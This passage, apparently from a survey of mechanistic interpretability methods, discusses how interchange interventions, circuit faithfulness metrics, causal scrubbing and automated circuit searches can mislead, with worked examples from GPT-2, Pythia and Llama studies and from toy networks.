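*Parasite Features* tested this with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to two of the new dimensions. The first experiment trained it on 400 pairs of sentences to make gender control the verb in Pythia-1b. Because many verbs could continue each sentence, the paper replaced IIA with a measure of how much a swap changed the relative probability of singular and plural verbs. Rotations had some effect, but the more flexible map worked more consistently across layers. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did equally well, and each kind of map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 12 in its best layer.

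That result is implausible, but the second experiment tested a plausible algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If the model stores this information, then replacing the stored value for the first sum with the value for the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. Interventions using the more flexible map changed the tens digit as predicted, most effectively in layer 20, and a researcher who ran no further tests might have reported finding the carry.

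The team did three further tests:

- *Mapping the plane.* They moved the activations of randomly chosen prompts to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. One direction in the plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed along a different direction, at right angles to it. When they did the same for a real dependency, the subject's number controlling the verb's number, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.
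- *Ablation.* Removing the plane lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing ten random planes, one at a time, left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is tiny, though larger than chance alone would usually produce, and other parts of a model sometimes compensate for an ablated one.
- *Absurd alternatives.* They trained new maps so that the carry would change the answer by some other number n, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. Every version reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%.

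The third test is the most persuasive. No sensible way of adding numbers uses a carry that adds 3, so a method that finds one would probably have found a carry that adds 10 whether or not Llama uses it. This removes the evidence for the carry but doesn't prove that Llama has none, and *Parasite Features* allows that the model may store one non-linearly.

The claim that the two directions are unrelated is harder to establish for addition than for grammar. *Parasite Features* doesn't formally define causal independence, but it proposes two signs, either of which should usually be enough: the directions concern unrelated concepts, or moving along one doesn't affect the point at which the other switches the output. Gender and verb number are plainly unrelated concepts, but a carry and the tens digit are related, so the claim about addition depends on tests of the second sign.

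### Outside the normal range

A patch can also mislead by combining activations that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason for this. If a network's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1, it contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In language models, the team found unusual activations after DAS patches, after adding the average difference between two classes, and after replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them.

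Leaving the normal range is harmless for many purposes if later layers don't respond to the difference. Grant and colleagues call it *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in some untested context. Their example has three neurons and labels an input "A" if the sum of their activations is above 0:

u1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

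The A input (1, 0, 1, 0) activates u1, and the A input (0, 1, 1, 0) activates u2. The B inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none of u1, u2 and u3. Subtracting the B average from the A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to either B input changes its label to A. The label of (0, 0, 1, 1) changes because u1 activates, as it does for the first A input. The label of (0, 0, 1, 0) changes only because u3 activates, which happens on none of the four original inputs. An experimenter who recorded only the labels would count both changes as equal successes.

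As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls patched activations towards the average of ordinary activations with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty brought the activations closer to normal without reducing IIA. In small artificial tasks, it also helped the learned map work on classes it hadn't been trained on. But a patch that stays closer to normal can still activate hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell harmless departures from harmful ones.

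A patched activation's distance from ordinary activations is a poor guide to whether the patch's success is genuine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value it reached on any test prompt, so it never fired on an ordinary run. After a successful patch, they could switch the pathways off to see whether the success was false, meaning that it depended on them. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", distance to the nearest ordinary activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on AUC-ROC at identifying the false successes, where 0.5 is chance. The false successes therefore tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones did.

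Liu and Chen's own test instead keeps each neuron in the later layers within the range it has on ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 or higher when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It would probably miss the gender-and-number map too, since ordinary plural subjects already push the later neurons towards "are".

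When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, those pathways supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task, even though the model's own mechanism was also available. This doesn't show how often such pathways exist in models where none was planted. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject–verb agreement, but only for a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from using the directions most likely to be genuine.

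### Evidence from the ordinary run

High intervention accuracy therefore shows that an experimenter can control the output from a particular place in the network in the way the algorithm predicts. To show that the network controls its output this way, researchers also need evidence from runs without interventions. That evidence must show that earlier layers write the variable along the same direction that later layers read.

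Makelov and colleagues looked for this evidence for their direction in the residual stream. Without using DAS, they calculated which direction most affects whether the name mover heads attend to one name or the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, where 1 means identical and two random directions would give about 0.03. On ordinary sentences, activations along the learned direction clearly separated the two orders of names, and the earlier heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote to it. Patching the residual stream also helps because everything the model adds at the last word passes through it, so no earlier component can send the same information around the patch. These checks were possible because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which heads send the signal and which receive it.

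## How can a circuit be told from a subgraph that happens to score well?

Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of GPT-2 small's attention heads form a circuit for the indirect-object task, including the heads that send and receive the position of the name. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how well the circuit alone still does the task. But a transformer has far more subgraphs than anyone could examine, and some may do well on that test without being the parts the model relies on.

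### The indirect-object circuit

The team worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. The 26 heads fall into seven classes, described here for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
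| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copy to find the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their logits |
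| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Some of these labels have good support. To check whether the three name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues used the heads' weights to calculate what each would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also changed either the position of the repeated name or the name itself, and patched the output of the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, and changing only the name had less than 8%. These earlier heads therefore mostly pass on which position to avoid, which the description "discard the repeated name" leaves out.

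The circuit does not fully explain how GPT-2 does the task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and the model fails if all of them after the first are ablated. Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads, which normally do something else or do the same thing weakly, made up for the loss.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

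Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, let M be the whole model, and let C∖K be the circuit without the parts in the set K.

- *Faithfulness:* |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness:* |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
- *Minimality:* for every part v there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

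The second and third criteria deal with backups. Suppose a network copies its input x, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, since A alone gives the right output when B is ablated to 0. But it isn't complete, because if we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit always outputs 0 while the network still gives the right output through B. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal by this definition. Removing A alone changes nothing, but removing A after B is gone makes the output always 0.

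The indirect-object circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. There are too many sets K to check them all for completeness. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that built K one part at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09. Most of the sets it found mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. Every head passed the minimality test, which required a change of only 1% of the model's logit difference.

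For comparison, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, so it scores better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone. Random sets K easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They tried passages that introduced John and Mary, added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and then broke off as John was handing something over. The model gave the wrong name, John, the higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Someone could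 have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but its result supports the claimed mechanism in a way that another ablation score would not.

### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure depends on choices that have little to do with the circuit. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scores for the same circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

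Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which fits the original claim better, the typical score rose well above 100%. The score fell when they replaced activations with ones from another sentence rather than with averages, and also when they ablated at every word position rather than only those the circuit specifies.

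A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged across sentences. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives Wang and colleagues' circuit much higher scores. The scores for individual sentences also vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a respectable average can come from large errors in opposite directions.

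Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. On this view, the two ablations test circuits for different tasks, and researchers should state which task they mean. This can't explain the effect of averaging in a different order, though, because that leaves the task unchanged.

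### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which parts belong to a circuit, but not what they do. The circuit would still score 87% if the name movers had the wrong label. *Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the labels too:

1. State what each part of the network computes. This implies that some inputs are interchangeable for that part, because it should compute the same thing on all of them.
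2. Replace each part's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen interchangeable input. If the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, any input will do.
3. Make all these replacements together, along every route to the output, and measure how much worse the network does.

In the XOR network from the start, if h1 computes OR, then (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are interchangeable for it, so its value may be 1, 1 or 2. If h2 computes AND, the three inputs other than (1,1) are interchangeable for it. With both neurons scrubbed, the output on (1,0) is 1, 1 or 2 instead of always 1, and on (1,1) it is −1, −1 or 0 instead of always 0. The average squared error over the four inputs is 1/3, not much better than the 1/2 we would get by copying the output from a random input. If h1 counts the ones instead, only (0,1) and (1,0) are interchangeable for it, and the error is 0. As before, both readings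 of h1 pass if the output only has to fall on the correct side of one half.

A hypothesis can pass this test without explaining anything. For example, the hypothesis that every neuron depends on every detail of the input makes no two inputs interchangeable, so nothing gets replaced and the score is perfect. The test also can't distinguish between labels that group the inputs the same way, such as "the number of ones" and "the square of the number of ones". If researchers look only at the average loss, replacements that help on some inputs can hide the harm on others.

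The method also takes a lot of computation because it treats each route from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, and a route can pass through or skip each of them, so there are 2^24 routes, or nearly 17 million, even before we count the heads in each layer separately.

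### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. The best-known method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works back from the output. It ablates each connection in turn and discards it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Subnetwork probing instead learns through training which parts it can switch off while keeping the output close to the original.

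Testing every connection exactly takes too long in a large model. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) instead estimates each effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, which is how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in that activation. The estimate can be badly wrong if the response isn't a straight line. For example, if the output is ReLU(a − 1) and patching changes a from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so EAP estimates 0. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between two values. Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which matches the true effect.

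These searches choose a circuit because it scores well, so its score can't be independent evidence that it is right. They can go wrong, for example, in the network with two copies of x. An ACDC search that tries A first discards it because removing it changes nothing, and then has to keep B. A search that tries B first keeps A instead, and either circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduces ACDC, an automated search for circuits, and reports that it recovered most of a language-model circuit that researchers had already found by hand. This shows that the search can save researchers time. But if the circuits found by hand are wrong or incomplete, search results that match them will be too.

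### Comparing circuits with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal judgements of a score with statistical tests. Each test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that stands unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Their three strictest tests use these null hypotheses:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit is about as likely to outscore the full model on a random input as the model is to outscore the circuit. (They allowed a tolerance of 0.1 around one half.)
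- *Independence:* once the circuit has been ablated, the score of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality:* removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one connection from them.

The tests were applied to six published circuits. Two belong to networks compiled from programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of x's in a text. Among the other four, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

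| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Proportion of x's | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | small, trained | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | small, trained | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit passes each of the three tests unless the data are strong evidence against it, so a bad circuit could pass if there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass the first two tests. The equivalence test also measures how often the circuit scores worse than the model, but not how much worse. A circuit that was always very slightly worse would fail, while one that was far better on half the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

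They therefore added two more flexible tests. A circuit passes the *sufficiency* test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits built from random paths between input and output. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that the two circuits aren't arbitrary, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a random circuit kept each connection with a probability of 0.9, it would contain all of a particular set of 50 connections only about 0.5% of the time.

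A circuit passes the *partial necessity* test if ablating it does more harm than ablating a random circuit. All four circuits from trained networks passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include any part of the network, the docstring circuit failed. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model did less harm than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from a similar sentence with key words changed, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from an ablation isn't enough to judge a circuit.

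They also found that removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or about half of those in the greater-than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

### Would the search find the same circuit again?

If a circuit belongs to the model, it shouldn't depend much on which example sentences the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this by repeating EAP-IG searches on 100 resampled datasets. They drew each dataset at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, so each one left out about a third of them.

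The Jaccard index measures agreement between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Across three tasks and three language models of up to a billion parameters, it averaged 0.561. At that score, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The average was higher with newly generated sentences (0.790) and paraphrased sentences (0.799).

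Part of the trouble comes from the network itself, because a connection's effect varies from sentence to sentence. When Méloux and colleagues calculated these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a typical connection's effect varied by about half its average. EAP's estimates varied more, often by more than the average. Because of this variation, a small change in the dataset can push a connection across the threshold for inclusion.

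Changing the settings of the search could matter even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three connections in common. On the indirect-object task, all seven combinations gave circuits that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Differences among circuits this poor are weak evidence of how much good ones would vary. But the two greater-than circuits each disagreed with the model on only about 20% of inputs, so poor faithfulness can't explain all of the instability.

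Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the results of repeated searches, and tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. They distinguish instability, which more data or a better estimate might reduce, from the deeper problem of several circuits fitting equally well however much data there is.

Two circuits can also have different connections but work the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using separate sets of common and rare tokens. The 75 resulting circuits looked specialised, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. This supports repeating the search and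 keeping only the connections found in most runs.

Their study also found a problem with how researchers usually score circuits. If a search keeps one connection from a head, many evaluations leave all of that head's outgoing connections intact. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search selected.

### Dead salmon

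In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional scenes. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar check, and turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The test compares the score on the real network, T, with the scores on B randomised copies:

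p = (1 + number of randomised copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

A small p means the randomised networks rarely do as well as the real one. If none of 20 randomised copies matches the real network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also partly randomise the network, keeping whatever they aren't asking about. For example, they could randomise one block of layers or use a half-trained version of the model.

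The paper's own experiments use probes rather than circuits. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised versions of BERT. The words of a review already carry much of the information about whether it is positive, and some of that information survives random processing. When probes were used to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat probes on the randomised models.

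Comparison with a randomised model may be too easy a test for circuits. A GPT-2 with random weights can't do the indirect-object task, so its circuits have no logit difference to recover. Even a circuit that clearly outscores those from randomised models may be one of many in the trained model that score equally well.

The paper's larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher should specify which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error:

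L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation e's answer to q)

D measures error. If each question is about the output after an interchange intervention, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, then L is 1 minus interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Faithfulness uses a much narrower set of questions, about the ordinary output after everything outside the circuit is removed.

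The choice of tests can decide which circuit we identify, as the network with two copies of x shows. If we compare only the outputs on each input, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error. Preferring small circuits rules out {A, B}, the complete one, and can't choose between the other two. Suppose we also test what happens when x is 0 and we set A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} doesn't include A, so it wrongly predicts 0. A similar test on B rules out {A}, and only {A, B} remains. We know which interventions to try in this network, but finding ones that separate the candidates in a large model is an unsolved problem. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until someone finds such interventions.

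### Networks with known circuits

*Tracr* compiles short programs into small transformers, so researchers know which circuit a search should find. Even then, which connections belong to the circuit depends on the ablation. In the network that computes the proportion of x's, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys information the program needs. The original tests of ACDC replaced activations with ones from other inputs, yet this connection was counted as part of the true circuit, so the searches appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues corrected the true circuit to match the ablation and ran every search over connections, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

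Such success probably doesn't carry over to trained networks. Shi and colleagues found that both compiled circuits passed all three strict tests, while none of the trained ones did. The published circuits for trained networks may be inaccurate, or trained networks may not divide neatly into a circuit and everything else. The compiled network for the proportion of x's has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, whereas in GPT-2 the parts outside a circuit perform other tasks, and some of them can take over when the circuit is damaged.

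InterpBench (2024) is a collection of small transformers whose weights come from training, but which were trained to follow a known circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) also covers ordinary language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on it. But nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so a high rank on those models shows that a method's circuits have good faithfulness scores, not that they are correct.

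To check the circuit search, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Ablations showed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit search then found the difference. This is better evidence about trained networks than a compiled program can give, but it confirms only that the search can tell two mechanisms apart, not that it finds every part of either.

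### Circuits with guarantees

All the tests so far try a limited number of inputs and replacement values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses tools for verifying neural networks to find circuits with provable guarantees. One holds over a continuous range of inputs, another holds over a continuous range of values for the parts outside the circuit, and others ensure several kinds of minimality. In its experiments, these circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by the usual sampling.

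The guarantee about replacement values deals with part of the problem that Miller and colleagues found, because a circuit can no longer pass through one convenient choice of ablation. It would also rule out the incomplete circuits in the network with two copies of x. The circuit {A} works if B is set to 0, but if B can take any value from 0 to 1, setting it to 1 makes the output wrong whenever x is 0.

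The method relies on *circuit monotonicity*, which means roughly that a circuit that meets a condition still meets it when more parts are added. The indirect-object circuit may not have this property. When Shi and colleagues removed its connections one after another, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and they cite the negative name movers as an example of the complications.

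## Is there one right explanation, and does it matter if there is not?

Even if a circuit passes a strict test or has a provable guarantee, other circuits may do just as well. An explanation is *identifiable* under a set of criteria if it is the only one that meets them. The direct way to check this is to list every possible explanation and test each one, but this is feasible only for tiny networks.

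In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on logic gates such as XOR, then searched for explanations in two directions. In one, they looked for circuits that reproduce the network's answers, then for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In the other, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for places in the network that match it under interventions.

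A search of one XOR network found 85 circuits that made no errors. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total. A search in the other direction, which started from two candidate algorithms, found 159 perfect minimal mappings between the algorithms and the network.

Larger networks have far more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of their networks, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by one count and from 8 to 3,700 by another. The numbers fell when one network learned several gates together. This may be because a network with more neurons than its task needs has room for extra routes, and further tasks use up some of that room. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper that also uses small networks and Boolean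 tasks, reports that wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that favour sparse networks were only weakly linked to uniqueness, so they don't reliably produce a network with a single explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also found multiple valid circuits in a larger network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The problem therefore extends beyond tasks with four possible inputs.

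### How the rules change the count

These counts depend partly on the kind of ablation. In the earlier network that copies x into two neurons, A and B, the circuit {A} is perfect if ablation sets B to 0, but not if it sets B to 1.

The rules for reading a neuron matter too. In the two-neuron XOR network, h1 can be 0, 1 or 2 and h2 can be 0 or 1, and the answer is "true" when h1 − 2·h2 is above one half. Suppose a reading may divide each neuron's values into two groups in any way and call either group "true". Four kinds of reading then give the right answer on all four inputs:

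| h1 counts as true when it is | h1 stands for | Rule for the output | Swap that refutes the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | OR | h1 and not h2 | none |
| 1 or 2 | OR | exactly one of h1 and h2 | h1 from (0,0) into (1,1) |
| 1 | XOR | h1 | h1 from (1,1) into (1,0) |
| 1 | XOR | h1 and not h2 | h1 from (1,1) into (1,0) |

Each kind comes in four versions, because we can swap "true" and "false" for either neuron, both or neither, and adjust the output rule to match. That makes 16 readings. If we require a neuron's higher values to mean "true", only the first two rows remain, with one version each, which leaves 2 readings.

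Interventions help more than a rule about labels does. The swap in the second row sets h1 to 0 while h2 is 1, and the network outputs "false" where the reading predicts "true". The swap in the last two rows sets h1 to 2 while h2 is 0, and the network outputs "true" where both readings predict "false". Only the reading in the first row passes, in four versions that differ only in their labels. Interventions don't always rule out this many readings, since the 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed them.

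### Which explanations really conflict?

Many explanations of the same network can be compatible. The four surviving versions of the XOR reading are equivalent, like the same temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so people who prefer different versions don't disagree about the network.

Other explanations describe the same process in different amounts of detail. The two earlier readings of h1, as a count and as OR, can both be true, because merging the values 1 and 2 turns the count into OR.

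Redundancy is a different situation. In the network with two copies of x, "A is enough to produce the output" and "B is enough to produce the output" are both true when ablation means setting a neuron to 0. A researcher who found {A} would be wrong only if she claimed that the network gets its answer through A and not through B. Many reports of circuits imply this stronger claim by referring to *the* circuit for a task.

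Two explanations conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention, as those in the first two rows of the table do. At most one of them can then be right, and an experiment can show which one is wrong. If two explanations both correctly predict the results of all of a researcher's tests, they can only conflict over tests the researcher didn't run. A total such as 45,500 doesn't measure how many of the explanations conflict in this way.

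### Several circuits in one language model

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, so they compare a few. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) points out that much of the literature assumes a model performs each task through one privileged mechanism. It gives a counterexample of two subgraphs that both do the indirect-object task perfectly and satisfy the usual criteria, but have a Jaccard index of only 0.041. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about eight connections at that level of overlap.

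Two searches that had each found most of a single mechanism would overlap far more than this. The model may have two routes to the answer, like A and B, or a subgraph may work in isolation but play little part in how the whole model gets its answer. Perfect accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found differences that look much more like redundancy. In their largest model, Pythia-1.4b, three searches using fresh samples of equally common tokens shared only 21–27% of the connections they found. But across the five models, a circuit found with one sample was almost exactly as accurate on another, at 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own sample.

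The team also looked at connections that the search found for only one range of token frequencies. These seem to be generally useful connections that the search happened to pick up in one case and not another, rather than a special mechanism for, say, rare tokens. Adding them to the connections common to all frequencies raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81–97% as much as on the original range. On their own, they gave 0% accuracy, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three searches.

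The connections common to all frequencies fit an existing account of copying. They involve many previous token heads and induction heads, two of the classes in the indirect-object circuit. In Pythia-1b, this common part included every head the team labelled an induction head.

The team also copied activations at the last token between sequences of different frequencies. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time. Later layers can evidently use either activation, though this doesn't prove that the earlier layers produced both in the same way. The search kept or dropped each connection at all positions in the text at once, so it could have missed a difference between positions.

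In the same study, circuits from two search methods, ACDC and EAP-IG, had a Jaccard index of only 0.28–0.60. In the three largest models, this low overlap is not good further evidence of many valid circuits, because EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered no more than 15% of the model's accuracy.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

An exhaustive search is possible in a language model if it covers only a small group of neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed. He couldn't run Goodfire's model, so he selected groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

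One of Yavuz's questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", stored the activations of the 12 neurons at the last token, and copied them into the run on the longer question. He did the same for other two-step questions. In 28 of 32 cases, the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

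The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, Yavuz found two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the answer alone.

Two groups of neurons that share no members may each be able to reverse a network's answer without being separate mechanisms, because simple addition could produce the same result. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 4, any five neurons reverse it, so two groups of five can do so without sharing a neuron. If the lead is 6, it takes seven, and any two groups of seven must overlap, even though the neurons work in the same way as before.

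Yavuz's results fit this picture fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was higher. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the comparison needs repeating. His subsets are also minimal only within the 12 neurons he selected, and other neurons in the model might work too.

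In an earlier part of the same study, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to 0 cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to 0 had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about a different capital changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so the model seems to need a constant signal from them. Someone who relied on ablation could have called them "capital-city neurons", and every test except the copying test would have supported that name.

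### When are two algorithms the same?

We need a definition of "the same algorithm" to tell equivalent explanations from rival ones in general. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The four relabelled versions of the XOR reading are equivalent by this definition.

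The definition of equivalence depends on what counts as implementing an algorithm. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that if any alignment map is allowed, all algorithms that solve a task are equivalent, at least for networks that meet the theorem's assumptions. Equivalence is therefore useful only with a stricter definition of implementation.

The paper also describes a way to compare two networks without first working out what either one does:

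1. Make altered copies of each network by changing only parts outside its circuit. The copies should still run the original algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check how often a network is closer to its own copy than to the other network. Call this share p.
4. Calculate the score, *congruity*, as 1 − |2p − 1|.

If both networks run the same algorithm, a network's own copy should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If its own copy is always closer, the score is 0.

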